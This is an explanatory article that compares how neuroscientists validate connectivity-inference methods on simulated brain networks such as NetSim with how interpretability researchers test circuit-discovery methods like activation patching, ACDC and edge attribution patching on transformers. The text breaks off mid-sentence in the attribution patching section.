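# Simulated-network validation in neuroscience and what it teaches circuit discovery in language models

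## Inferring circuits in brains and in language models

Circuit inference is the attempt to work out which units of a network act on which others, using records of the network's activity or the effects of disturbing it. In neuroscience, the units are neurons or whole brain regions. In language models, they are parts of a transformer, the type of artificial neural network behind most systems that generate text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, use circuit inference to find the parts of a model that carry out a particular behaviour.

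In both fields, a method for inferring circuits will nearly always return one, but the output doesn't show whether that circuit is correct. Researchers therefore test their methods on networks whose circuits they already know, and score the output against the known circuit, called the ground truth. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya, 2017), a review of methods for recordings of single neurons, treats testing on data from a simulated network with a known connection matrix as the first step in validating any method. Interpretability researchers now build transformers around a circuit chosen in advance for the same purpose.

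### What counts as a connection

Neuroscientists use "connectivity" in several senses. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring between neurons or regions. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two units. Effective connectivity is the directed causal influence of one unit on another. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) stress that researchers can report a functional link without assuming anything about its cause, because they test only whether two records are independent. Estimating effective connectivity usually requires an explicit model of how activity in one place changes activity in another, with the strength of each coupling as a parameter to fit.

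Two neurons can be connected in one of these senses but not in another. If neuron A sends input to both B and C, then B and C will tend to fire together, so they have a functional link even though no synapse joins them. Magrans de Abril and colleagues point out that a real synapse may also be undetectable in a recording because the sending neuron was silent or other neurons were strongly inhibiting the receiving one.

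Neuroscientists often want to know the brain's wiring, and in small animals they can map it, though slowly. The team that mapped the central nervous system of the male fruit fly cut it into thin slices, scanned them with an electron microscope and traced the neurons using AI and manual proofreading. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* describes mapping them as "not yet possible". Scanners can trace large fibre bundles in living people, but the reconstructions of long pathways contain false links and gaps, according to *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness*.

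Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how signals flow through it. Researchers reconstructed the full nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* in the mid-1980s, but what most of the connections do remains unclear, as Biswas and Shlizerman (2022) point out in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*. One wiring diagram can support several patterns of activity, partly because pairs of neurons influence each other along parallel pathways and partly because chemical modulators change how the synapses behave. Biswas and Shlizerman argue that learning how signals flow requires recording the neurons' activity.

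The recordings are also limited, because researchers must give up either coverage or speed. According to Magrans de Abril and colleagues, electrode arrays follow a few hundred neurons at about 10,000 samples per second. Fluorescence imaging can cover a hundred thousand neurons, about 80% of a zebrafish brain, but at less than one frame per second, so a signal can cross several synapses between two frames.

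### Two measures of a link

The simplest evidence for a link is correlation, which reveals neither its direction nor whether it is direct. Partial correlation deals with part of the problem. It is the correlation left between two signals after the linear contribution of the other recorded signals is removed. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the recorded signals and $R$ is its inverse, the partial correlation between units $i$ and $j$ is

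$$PC_{ij} = -\frac{R_{ij}}{\sqrt{R_{ii}R_{jj}}}$$

With only three units, the formula for B and C given A reduces to

$$r_{BC\cdot A} = \frac{r_{BC} - r_{AB}\,r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}}$$

If neurons B and C above each correlate with A at 0.8, the relations are linear, and A is the only thing B and C share, then they correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A researcher could easily mistake this for a strong connection between them. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.64 − 0.64, so the partial correlation is zero. This works only because the electrodes recorded A, which let the researcher subtract its contribution. Partial correlation is also symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of a connection.

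Granger causality uses time to supply one. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, set it out as a comparison of two regressions. The first predicts the present value of a signal $X$ from its own past and the past of any other recorded signals $Z$. The second adds the past of $Y$. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the prediction error of the first regression and $\varepsilon'$ for that of the second, the Granger causality from $Y$ to $X$ is

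$$F_{Y\to X|Z} = \ln\frac{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{var}(\varepsilon')}$$

If the past of $Y$ does not improve the prediction, the two variances are equal and the measure is zero. A value of 0.2 means the error variance is about 22% larger without $Y$ than with it.

Despite its name, Granger causality measures prediction. Friston and colleagues class it as directed functional connectivity, and Barnett and colleagues write that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously. In *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, Barrett and Barnett (2013) discuss a case in which the equation that generates $X$ contains a term for $Y$, but the past of $X$ already fully determines $Y$. $Y$ then adds nothing to the prediction, so the Granger causality from $Y$ to $X$ is zero. Critics had presented this as a failure, but Barrett and Barnett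 answer that zero is correct because $Y$ has no independent influence once the past of $X$ is taken into account. In *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) similarly reply to later critics that the measure concerns directed information flow, and that a researcher who wants the mechanism should fit a model of it.

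The reply is reasonable, but it complicates validation. When Granger causality scores poorly against a wiring diagram, the estimate may have been bad, or the measure may never have been meant to recover the wiring.

### Scoring an inferred network

When the true network is known, scoring a method only requires comparing its inferred network with the true one and counting four kinds of result. A false positive is a link that the method returned but the true network lacks, and a false negative is a link in the true network that the method missed. A true positive is a link that both networks have, and a true negative is a possible link that both lack.

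In *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity*, Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues (2013) studied a circuit in the stomatogastric ganglion of a crab, where three units known as PD, LP and PY fire in turn to produce a steady rhythm. Physiologists had already established that five of the six possible directed links between these units exist and that no direct synapse runs from PY to PD. An earlier Granger analysis, using a linear model of firing rates, had found three strong links that followed the order of firing, from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY to PD. Compared with the known wiring, this result had two true positives, one false positive and three false negatives.

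Gerhard and colleagues replaced the linear model with one that predicts individual spikes. All six links passed a test of statistical significance, including the absent one. When the team instead ranked the links by the size of the fitted influence, the absent link came last in recordings from four separate preparations. They call the result effective connectivity, meaning directed causal influence, and estimated it by fitting the model's coupling terms to the recorded spikes.

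Turning a ranking into a diagram requires choosing a threshold. Lowering it admits more of the real links and more of the false ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate, TP/(TP + FN), against the false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen real link scores higher than a randomly chosen absent one. The crab ranking has an area of 1 because the one absent link ranks below all five real ones, but Gerhard and colleagues used prior knowledge of roughly how many links to expect to set the threshold.

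The area under the ROC curve can also make a method look better than it is when real links are rare. Suppose 495 of the 9,900 possible directed links among 100 neurons exist. A method that finds 90% of them at a false positive rate of 5% returns about 446 real links and 470 false ones, so its precision, the fraction of reported links that are real, is 0.49. Magrans de Abril and colleagues warn of this bias and describe an alternative for sparse networks, the area under a curve of precision against the true positive rate. The warning also applies to transformers whenever the circuit is a small fraction of the model.

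### The transformer as a graph

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that might come next. A transformer has a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, which two types of component update in each layer. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which are small networks of artificial neurons) process the vector at each position separately. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits for the next token.

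*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers represent a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, or sometimes individual neurons inside the blocks. The edges are the paths by which one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a small subgraph said to carry out a particular behaviour, and circuit discovery is the automated search for one.

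An edge in a language model differs from a synapse. All components add to one shared stream, so every component in a later layer can read what a head writes. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that many interpretability studies use, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each. That makes 156 components, and nearly all pairs in different layers have a path between them. The direction of each edge is always known because signals within one pass run only from earlier layers to later ones, whereas coupling in the brain is largely reciprocal, as Friston and colleagues note.

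### One activation patch

Researchers mainly use interventions to find out which of these paths matter. The basic intervention is the activation patch, which replaces an internal activation with its value from a different prompt and measures the effect on the output. A common test behaviour is naming the indirect object of a sentence. For example, the natural next word after "When Anna and Peter sat down, Peter passed the salt to" is "Anna", while after "When Anna and Peter sat down, Anna passed the salt to" it is "Peter". The two prompts differ in one word, and they line up position by position if each name is a single token. A patch on one attention head works as follows, using made-up numbers.

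1. Run the model on the first prompt and record the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Peter". Say the difference is 3.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and store the output of every component. The same difference is now, say, −3.
3. Run the first prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output at the final position with the stored value from the second prompt. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.
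4. Read off the new difference. Say it is 1.

Swapping the whole prompt moved the difference by 6, and swapping this one head moved it by 2, so the patch accounts for a third of the gap. The researcher repeats this for each head and MLP block and looks for large effects. Patching a single edge works the same way, except that only one later component receives the altered value. Each edge needs its own run, so researchers often use attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

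A patch can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both sentences call for a name, so a head that helps the model predict that a name comes next, and does so identically in both, will show no effect however much the model relies on it. Other heads might have stood out if the researcher had instead replaced the repeated "Peter" with a third name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the results vary with how the researcher alters the prompt and with the quantity used to score the output. The paper adds that an effect shows that a component is causally relevant but not what it computes.

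### Whether a link exists and whether a behaviour depends on it

Neuroscientists often have to infer whether a link exists, such as a synapse from PY to PD. The answer does not depend on which rhythm the crab's neurons are producing. In a transformer, the links are already known because every weight is in a file, and almost every component has a path to every later one. Researchers instead have to infer which of those links a given behaviour uses.

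For the crab, a false positive was a link drawn where there is no synapse. In a transformer, it is an edge that the method includes but the behaviour does not depend on, even though the edge exists and may well carry a signal. A false negative is an edge that the behaviour depends on but the method leaves out.

The question of whether a behaviour depends on an edge is also less sharply defined, because the answer can vary with the prompts used to represent the behaviour, the measure of the output and how much loss of performance the researcher will tolerate. For example, an edge could matter a great deal for sentences with two names and not at all for arithmetic. So although the weights of an ordinary language model are fully known, they do not provide a list of correct circuits to score against, which is why researchers build transformers around a specified circuit.

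### The argument from full access

There is a good case that interpretability researchers escape most of what makes circuit inference hard in brains. Chris Olah makes this case in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists the advantages of working on an artificial network and urges colleagues to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". Olah studies artificial networks and says he knows little about neuroscience.

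The first advantage of an artificial network is complete recording. A researcher can read every neuron's response to any number of inputs, without noise, and can return later to find the same neurons unchanged. Unrecorded neurons therefore no longer defeat partial correlation, and slow frame rates no longer hide the order of events. Second, the researcher has the weights as well as the connections. Olah observes that even a complete map of a brain's connections would not give their strengths or show which excite and which inhibit. Third, anyone can set any neuron to any value and edit individual parameters, whereas neuroscientists can only silence neurons or force them to fire. One of Olah's examples is a game-playing agent that researchers blinded to one enemy by ablating features, while leaving its other skills intact. Finally, laboratories in different countries can work on identical copies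 of one network and build on each other's findings, whereas an animal's neurons die with it.

Some of Olah's note applies less directly to language models. Its main examples are image models, in which many neurons share the same weights. The early visual stages of one well-studied network therefore contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the corresponding first visual area of the human brain. A transformer also applies the same weights at every token position, but this helps less in a model with billions of parameters. The note's points about recording, intervention and identical copies hold for any transformer whose weights the researcher has.

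Full access to a network provides complete data and makes experiments easy to run, but it doesn't settle whether the conclusions are right. In the note, Olah calls separating correlation from causation one of the thorniest problems in understanding artificial neurons. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions left once the readable source code is gone. Someone with that file can inspect and change any instruction and run the program as often as they like, and can still misread what it does. Later sections test the argument from full access against specific sources of error, starting with how those errors appeared in simulated brain data.

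## How simulated brain scans tested connectivity methods

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity across a whole living human brain indirectly, by measuring the local changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity. Researchers average this BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal over each region they want to study, then apply a connectivity method to the resulting time series, one per region. They can rarely check the results. Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series*, point out that there is little scope for direct experiments on the underlying processes and that few animal studies bear on them. Simulated data have therefore been the main test of connectivity methods.

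In 2011, Stephen Smith, Miller and colleagues published NetSim in *Network modelling methods for FMRI*. They describe it as the most extensive test of connectivity methods on simulated brain scans. At the time, researchers were applying many different connectivity methods to brain scans with almost no careful validation. Smith's team built 28 simulations, each with 50 simulated subjects, and ran 38 methods on them. The FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page still offers the simulated scans and the true networks, and many later researchers have used them to test new methods.

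### From a chosen network to a simulated scan

Each simulation begins with a network of directed links. The smallest network has five regions. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026), which reuses it, lists its links as a chain from region 1 through 2, 3 and 4 to 5, plus a shortcut from 1 to 5. The ten-region network joins two copies of the five-region network with a single link. *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity* describes the first four simulations as having 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions and no added confounds. The other simulations vary factors such as session length and faults in the data.

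The second step generates neural activity. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, who used the same simulator, give its equation as

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma A z + C u$$

Here $z$ is the activity of all the regions, and the matrix $A$ holds the strength of each directed link in the true network. The diagonal entries of $A$ are −1, so activity in a region dies away unless something sustains it. The inputs $u$ are random, and $C$ gives each region its own input. Each input switches between a high state that lasts 2.5 seconds on average and a low state that lasts 10 seconds on average, to imitate a person at rest. The constant $\sigma$ sets the speed of the system. Stephen Smith's team chose it so that activity in one region follows activity in another by about 50 milliseconds. This is towards the upper end of most real delays, and the team chose it to give timing-based methods the best realistic case.

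A scanner cannot measure $z$, so the third step converts it into a BOLD signal with the balloon model, a set of nonlinear equations for how blood vessels respond to neural activity. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues, 2019) reports that in adults this response trails the firing of neurons by three to six seconds. The simulator varies the delay between regions with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds.

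Finally, the simulator adds random measurement noise and keeps one value every three seconds, so a standard ten-minute session yields 200 values per region. The connectivity methods receive only those values, and the researchers compare each method's estimate with the links in $A$.

The neural and blood-flow equations come from dynamic causal modelling (DCM). Researchers normally fit these equations to a real scan to estimate the connections that produced it. Stephen Smith's team instead set the connections and used the equations to simulate the scan, a choice that later drew criticism.

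### What the methods recovered

NetSim scores methods separately on detecting links and on identifying their direction. The detection score, c-sensitivity, is the fraction of real links that a method rates above 95% of the absent ones. The direction score, d-accuracy, is the fraction of real links whose direction the method identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

On good-quality data, the methods most sensitive to the presence of links were partial correlation, regularised inverse covariance and several Bayes-net methods. Plain correlation also did fairly well. Bayes-net methods search for a diagram of arrows that accounts for which regions are statistically independent of which others. Regularised inverse covariance is partial correlation with a penalty that forces small, noisy values to zero. The penalty helps because 50 regions make 1,225 pairs, and 200 time points are too few to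 estimate them all reliably. *Functional connectomics from resting-state fMRI* (Smith, Vidaurre and colleagues, 2013), a review, reports that such regularised methods were the most accurate on simulated networks of up to 50 regions.

Methods that use higher-order statistics (features of the data beyond averages and covariances) were less sensitive. Lag-based methods, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly. Of the faults the team added to the data, badly drawn regions did the most damage.

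The direction of a connection was harder to recover than its presence. Correlation and partial correlation do not show direction, and Bielczyk and colleagues report that most methods for estimating causal interactions stayed at chance level. The best method, Patel's τ, was nearly 65% accurate according to Ji, Liu and colleagues (2016) in *Learning Effective Connectivity Network Structure from fMRI Data*. They also report that Patel's κ, its companion measure for the presence of connections, did worse than partial correlation, regularised inverse covariance and the Bayes-net methods. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reports results on the 50-region simulation, whose true network consists of ten groups of five regions. Patel's τ had an area under the ROC curve of 0.55, where 0.5 is random, and the paper's new method reached 0.95.

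### Why presence was easier than direction

Partial correlation did well because it removes indirect links. Suppose region A acts on B and B acts on C, and each of these pairs has a correlation of 0.8. If the relations are linear and nothing else connects the regions, A and C correlate at 0.64, although neither acts directly on the other. Their partial correlation given B is zero, by the same arithmetic as for two neurons with a shared input, so the false link disappears. The links from A to B and from B to C remain.

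Plain correlation detects the false link but ranks it below both real ones, so it can still score fairly well. The same is true in NetSim's five-region network. If we assume for simplicity that every link has a weight of 0.4, every region has independent noise of the same size and effects are instantaneous, the five real links have correlations between 0.36 and 0.40, and none of the five absent ones exceeds 0.20. A threshold of 0.3 would then recover the network exactly. When links differ a lot in strength, correlation can rank a false link above a real one. For example, a real link with a correlation of 0.5 would rank below the false one in the chain, which has a correlation of 0.64.

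The correlations in the chain don't show which way the arrows run. All three would be exactly the same if C acted on B and B acted on A, or if B acted on both A and C. A longer scan would only estimate the same three correlations more precisely.

Correlations can identify one arrangement, in which A and C both act on B but not on each other. A and C are then uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given B is not zero. If each correlates with B at 0.6, the partial correlation is (0 − 0.36)/0.64, or about −0.56. Bayes-net methods use this pattern to infer that both arrows point into B. When partial correlation is used to detect links, the same pattern produces false ones, which is partly why Sanchez-Romero and colleagues excluded partial correlation from their tests. They note that the false value can become very large when two regions share several targets.

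NetSim's five-region network contains this arrangement once, where regions 1 and 4 both act on region 5. In the simplified version above, the false partial correlation between 1 and 4 is only −0.13, compared with at least 0.32 for every real link, so it does little harm. Partial correlation would work less well in a dense network, where many regions share targets.

The same example shows that correlations reveal little about direction. A method that uses only correlations between simultaneous values, and assumes there are no feedback loops, can determine the direction of only two of the five links, the ones from 1 and 4 into 5. The other three could run in several ways without changing the pattern of independence. Picking at random among those possibilities would give the correct direction for 70% of the five links on average, even with unlimited data.

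Bielczyk and colleagues explain that Patel's τ instead marks when each region is active and compares two conditional probabilities. If X drives Y, Y should usually be active when X is, but other inputs can activate Y while X is quiet. Suppose X is active in 20 images, Y in 30, and both in 15. Y is active in 75% of the images in which X is active, and X is active in 50% of those in which Y is, so τ indicates that X drives Y. Both fractions have the same numerator, so the inferred direction depends only on which region is active more often. A difference in noise or blood flow between the regions could change those counts and reverse the result.

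### Why timing-based methods failed

Granger causality is meant to find the direction of influence by testing whether the past of one signal improves the prediction of another. In NetSim, though, the influence takes about 50 milliseconds to arrive and the scanner takes a reading only every 3 seconds, so most of the effect has passed by the next reading.

Jason Smith, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying effective connectivity parameters in simulated fMRI*, describe the problem with an autoregressive model, which predicts the present state of the regions from an earlier one:

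$$x_t = A x_{t-\tau} + G\varepsilon_t$$

In this equation $\tau$ is the sampling interval and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The matrix $A$ describes influence from one sample to the next, and $G$ describes all influence between regions within a single interval. Most Granger analyses of fMRI use only $A$. When sampling is slow, much of the real influence ends up in $G$, where it looks like a simultaneous correlation and its order in time is lost. Jason Smith's team suggests analysing both matrices.

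Blood flow causes a separate error because its delay after neural activity varies from region to region. A delay of five seconds would preserve the order of events if it were the same everywhere. But if region X acts on region Y after 50 milliseconds, and the blood response takes 5.5 seconds in X and 5 seconds in Y, the signal from Y rises 450 milliseconds before the signal from X. A timing-based method will then tend to infer that Y drives X.

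If the delays in two NetSim regions vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds each, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds, which is 14 times the neural delay. Assuming a normal distribution, the response in the driven region would come first in about 47% of linked pairs. A method that inferred direction only from the order of the responses would therefore be right just 53% of the time, even with continuous, noiseless sampling.

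Faster scanners deal with only one of these errors. Stephen Smith and Vidaurre note in their review that sluggish blood flow ultimately limits what finer sampling can add, and they suggest that lag-based methods are better suited to electrical recordings. The FSL Course's *Resting-State fMRI* slides (2026) now recommend taking an image about once a second, three times as often as NetSim's standard setting. They still teach partial correlation as the way to separate direct links from indirect ones. *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, a study of real scans, suggests that the blood-flow problem also occurs outside simulations.

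Granger causality may still have a narrower use in fMRI. Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, note that neuroscientists often want to know whether a connection changes between two tasks, or between patients and healthy people. They therefore used simulations to test whether Granger causality measured from BOLD signals is systematically related to its value at the neural level. A comparison between two tasks in the same person is less affected by the blood-flow error, because a region with a slow response will usually be slow in both. That would not correct a wiring diagram inferred from a single condition, which is what NetSim tested.

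### Pooling subjects to recover direction

Later in 2011, *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions* (Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour) challenged the pessimistic result on direction. All 38 methods in NetSim had analysed one subject at a time. Ramsey and colleagues reanalysed the same simulated scans with a two-stage procedure that combines subjects.

The first stage uses an algorithm called IMaGES to find the links but not their directions. According to lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, it scores a candidate network for each subject and then averages the scores. Averaging makes it unlikely that a link appearing in one subject by chance will be kept. The score rewards a close fit and penalises extra links, and the algorithm strengthens the penalty to counteract false associations that arise from measuring neural activity indirectly.

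The second stage infers the direction of each link from the shape of the data's distribution. If X and the noise in Y are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), a linear model from X to Y fits exactly as well as one from Y to X. With skewed or heavy-tailed data, the correct model, from X to Y, leaves an unexplained part of Y that is independent of X, while the reverse model leaves an unexplained part of X that still depends on Y, even though the two are uncorrelated. Detecting this dependence takes a lot of data, which is one reason to pool subjects.

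In most simulations, nearly every link Ramsey and colleagues reported was real. Over 90% of their arrows were correct in most conditions, and they recovered over 80% of the true arrows. They also argue that the improvement does not come only from a larger sample.

This is strong evidence that the simulated scans contained information about direction that the original 38 methods missed. However, the pooling averages over subjects and relies on their all having the same network. *A pooling-LiNGAM algorithm for effective connectivity analysis of fMRI data*, which used the 250-minute version of the five-region simulation, describes its 50 subjects as having the same links with slightly different strengths. Real volunteers may differ in which connections are active, and patients may differ more.

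Careless pooling can also create false links. Suppose two regions are unrelated within each of two subjects, but one subject has higher readings in both. Joining the two recordings end to end produces a correlation, because high values in one region go with high values in the other. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues avoid this by subtracting each region's average within each session before joining the recordings.

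Their own tests extended the approach to networks with feedback. They used NetSim's simulator to generate scans from 18 small networks containing loops, with an image every 1.2 seconds, and joined ten sessions at a time to get 5,000 time points. They also tested the best methods on larger networks that followed the wiring of the macaque brain. Averaged over all the simulations, several methods were right about more than 80% of the arrows they drew, and two new ones, which use non-Gaussian features of the signal, also found more than 80% of the true arrows.

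Hyvarinen and Smith (2013) improved direction-finding between pairs of regions by comparing the likelihood of the two possible directions for non-Gaussian data. Bielczyk and colleagues report that this approach clearly outperformed all previously tested methods on the NetSim benchmark, but they warn that it can infer the wrong direction when the signal is noisier in one region than in the other. Noise varies across the brain in real scans, so a high NetSim score doesn't guarantee a correct direction there.

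### The objection to NetSim's ground truth

Jason Smith and colleagues raised the more basic objection that NetSim's ground truth specified the location and strength of interactions, but its scoring ignored what kind of interaction each method was designed to find. Simulated data contain only the kinds of interaction that researchers put in, so if a method looks for another kind, its failure is trivial and doesn't show how it would perform on a real brain.

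To address this, they compared only methods with compatible mathematics. They derived a single equation that covers three approaches: multivariate autoregressive models, a stochastic form of DCM that allows random neural fluctuations, and switching linear dynamic systems, in which the connections can change with the task. They then generated scans from that equation and applied all three methods to them. Each method identified the connections better than chance, and the switching linear method estimated them most accurately in every type of comparison.

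This kind of test is fairer to each method but less useful for choosing between very different ones. It also assumes that the researcher already knows what kind of interaction to look for. Jason Smith and colleagues accept that the true dynamics in a living brain are surely complex and that different methods may detect different aspects of them.

*Network discovery with DCM* (Friston, Li and colleagues, 2011) shows how much a method gains when its assumptions match the simulator. The team simulated data from networks of four regions and used DCM to choose among the 64 possible sets of two-way connections. DCM found the right set in all 200 simulations, which the team compared favourably with NetSim's results. But they had used the same model to generate and analyse the data, and they caution that this match isn't guaranteed with real data. The search also treated every connection as two-way,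 so it tested whether DCM could identify which regions were linked, but not whether it could identify the direction of a one-way link.

The objection explains the failure of Granger causality less well than it explains some of NetSim's other results. Granger causality tests for delayed influence, and the simulated neural activity contained it, with a delay chosen to help the method. The failure is therefore due more to blood flow and sampling, which NetSim simulated and which also affect real scans.

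The objection applies more strongly to the higher-order methods. According to Sanchez-Romero and colleagues, the filter that Stephen Smith's team applied to the simulated signals reduced the non-Gaussian features these methods need. They also point out that all but one of the 28 simulations used only positive connections and that only 2 included feedback loops. Yet neuroscientists commonly assume that most connections between areas of the cortex run both ways. Results on one kind of loop did not carry over to another. A method called GIMME was almost perfect on NetSim's five-region loop but had low accuracy on its network of regions that act on each other in pairs.

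### Forty-two methods on five kinds of data

Testing methods on several simulators can show how far their ranking depends on the simulator. In *A systematic framework for functional connectivity measures*, Wang, Bénar and colleagues (2014) ran 42 methods on more than 10,000 data sets from five kinds of simulator. Two imitate brain recordings. One produces electrical signals like those that electroencephalography (EEG) picks up from the scalp, and the other produces fMRI signals with the same type of equations as NetSim. The remaining three are purely mathematical. One is linear, and the other two, the Rössler and Hénon systems, are strongly nonlinear.

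For each simulator and setting, the team generated data from 154 networks, covering every possible arrangement of five links among five regions. They gave all the links in a network the same strength and averaged each method's area under the ROC curve over the 154 networks.

The ranking of connectivity methods changed from one simulator to the next. In the summary below, transfer entropy is a measure from information theory, equivalent to Granger causality for Gaussian data. Coherence is correlation at particular frequencies, and mutual information measures any form of statistical dependence.

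| Simulated data | Methods that did well | Methods that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| EEG | Granger causality and transfer entropy, even with weaker links | Mutual information and one form of coherence |
| fMRI | Most families with strong links; correlation and coherence slightly ahead with weaker ones | Granger causality and transfer entropy slightly behind with weaker links |
| Linear | Granger causality | Correlation and mutual information |
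| Rössler | None reliably | All families |
| Hénon | Granger causality, transfer entropy and coherence, with weak links | Most methods, once links were stronger |

Granger causality did well on simulated EEG but failed in NetSim. On the Rössler data, it even did better with weak links than with strong ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for every type of data and recommend combining several.

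Wang and colleagues' fMRI results look much more favourable than NetSim's, partly because they used more data. When links were strong, 28 of the 42 methods ranked every real link above every absent one using windows of 600 time points, but only six did with windows of 50. The full simulated recordings had 5,120 points, equivalent to nearly three hours of scanning, compared with ten minutes in a standard NetSim session. Wang and colleagues estimate that most methods need about 100 minutes of fMRI data, which they admit is difficult to collect.

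They also seem to have used the same blood-flow response in every region, since they list regional differences as a variation for others to try. That would remove one of the two main obstacles to Granger causality. Noise remained a problem. In the fMRI simulations, all the methods that estimate direction failed once the noise's amplitude exceeded about 18% of the signal's, though several undirected methods still worked when the noise was larger than the signal. In Sanchez-Romero and colleagues' simulated scans, the noise was about half the size of the signal.

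Wang and colleagues then reanalysed NetSim's own data. They searched systematically for the best settings and averaged each method's estimates over many short windows. Some correlation and coherence methods could then recover the true networks exactly, so part of the gap between methods in the original study may reflect how well Stephen Smith's team had tuned each one. Granger causality still performed poorly, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attributed to weak connections. Regional differences in blood flow are at least as plausible an explanation, because NetSim included them.

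Wang and colleagues could choose settings by checking them against known networks, which a neuroscientist with a real scan can't do. Even with a perfect area under the curve, a researcher still has to choose a threshold, which Wang and colleagues describe as an unresolved problem. Ursino, Ricci and Magosso (2020), in *Transfer Entropy as a Measure of Brain Connectivity*, call the 42-method benchmark the most complete study of its kind, but note that it scores links only as present or absent, so it doesn't show whether a larger estimate means a stronger connection. Every link in the benchmark also had the same strength, which made the task easier for plain correlation. Correlation has the most trouble when a direct link is weak and an indirect one is strong.

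Newer simulators include more of the features that cause errors in real scans. *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations* (2026) describes one with 68 regions, real anatomical wiring and a separate blood-flow response for each region. It generates 10,000 simulated subjects in each of two conditions, and in one of them the connections change during the scan. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* still uses a simulator adapted from NetSim, but adds a 28-region network derived from the macaque brain, with ten feedback loops.

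*SCDM* (2026) introduces another fMRI benchmark with known directed links, and one version hides some of the sources of activity. Before testing any serious method, the benchmark's designers ran simple baselines on the data to make sure the problem was "neither trivially easy nor unrecoverable", since a benchmark that every method passes, or that none can pass, cannot separate good methods from bad ones.

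## Transformers built with known circuits, and how discovery methods score on them

NetSim's designers chose a network, then simulated scans of it. Similarly, researchers who test circuit discovery on transformers choose a small program, build a transformer that runs it, and check whether a discovery method finds the parts of the transformer that the program uses.

Most of the discovery methods tested on these transformers need pairs of prompts, with a clean prompt that brings out the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. They remove an edge from the circuit by replacing its value on the clean prompt with its value on the corrupted one. The methods differ in how they choose which edges to remove.

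### Removing edges one by one

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works backwards from the model's output:

1. Treat the whole graph as the circuit, and choose a threshold τ.
2. Start at the output node. Patch one of the edges that enter it, while keeping the patches on any edges already removed.
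3. Compare the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If patching the edge raises the divergence by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for every edge into that node, then do the same for the node before it, and continue back to the inputs.

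If τ is 0.01 and the removals so far have produced a divergence of 0.030, the algorithm removes the next edge if that raises the divergence to 0.034, but keeps it if removal would raise the divergence to 0.060. Each decision depends on the earlier ones, so the order in which edges are tested can change the result, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which it did.

ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests, and its graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is good evidence that ACDC kept few edges that didn't belong, but it doesn't show how many it missed.

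### Estimating all the edges at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching an edge from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as the edge's value changes. If $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the values that the edge carries on the two prompts, and $L$ is a measure of the output such as the difference between two logits, then

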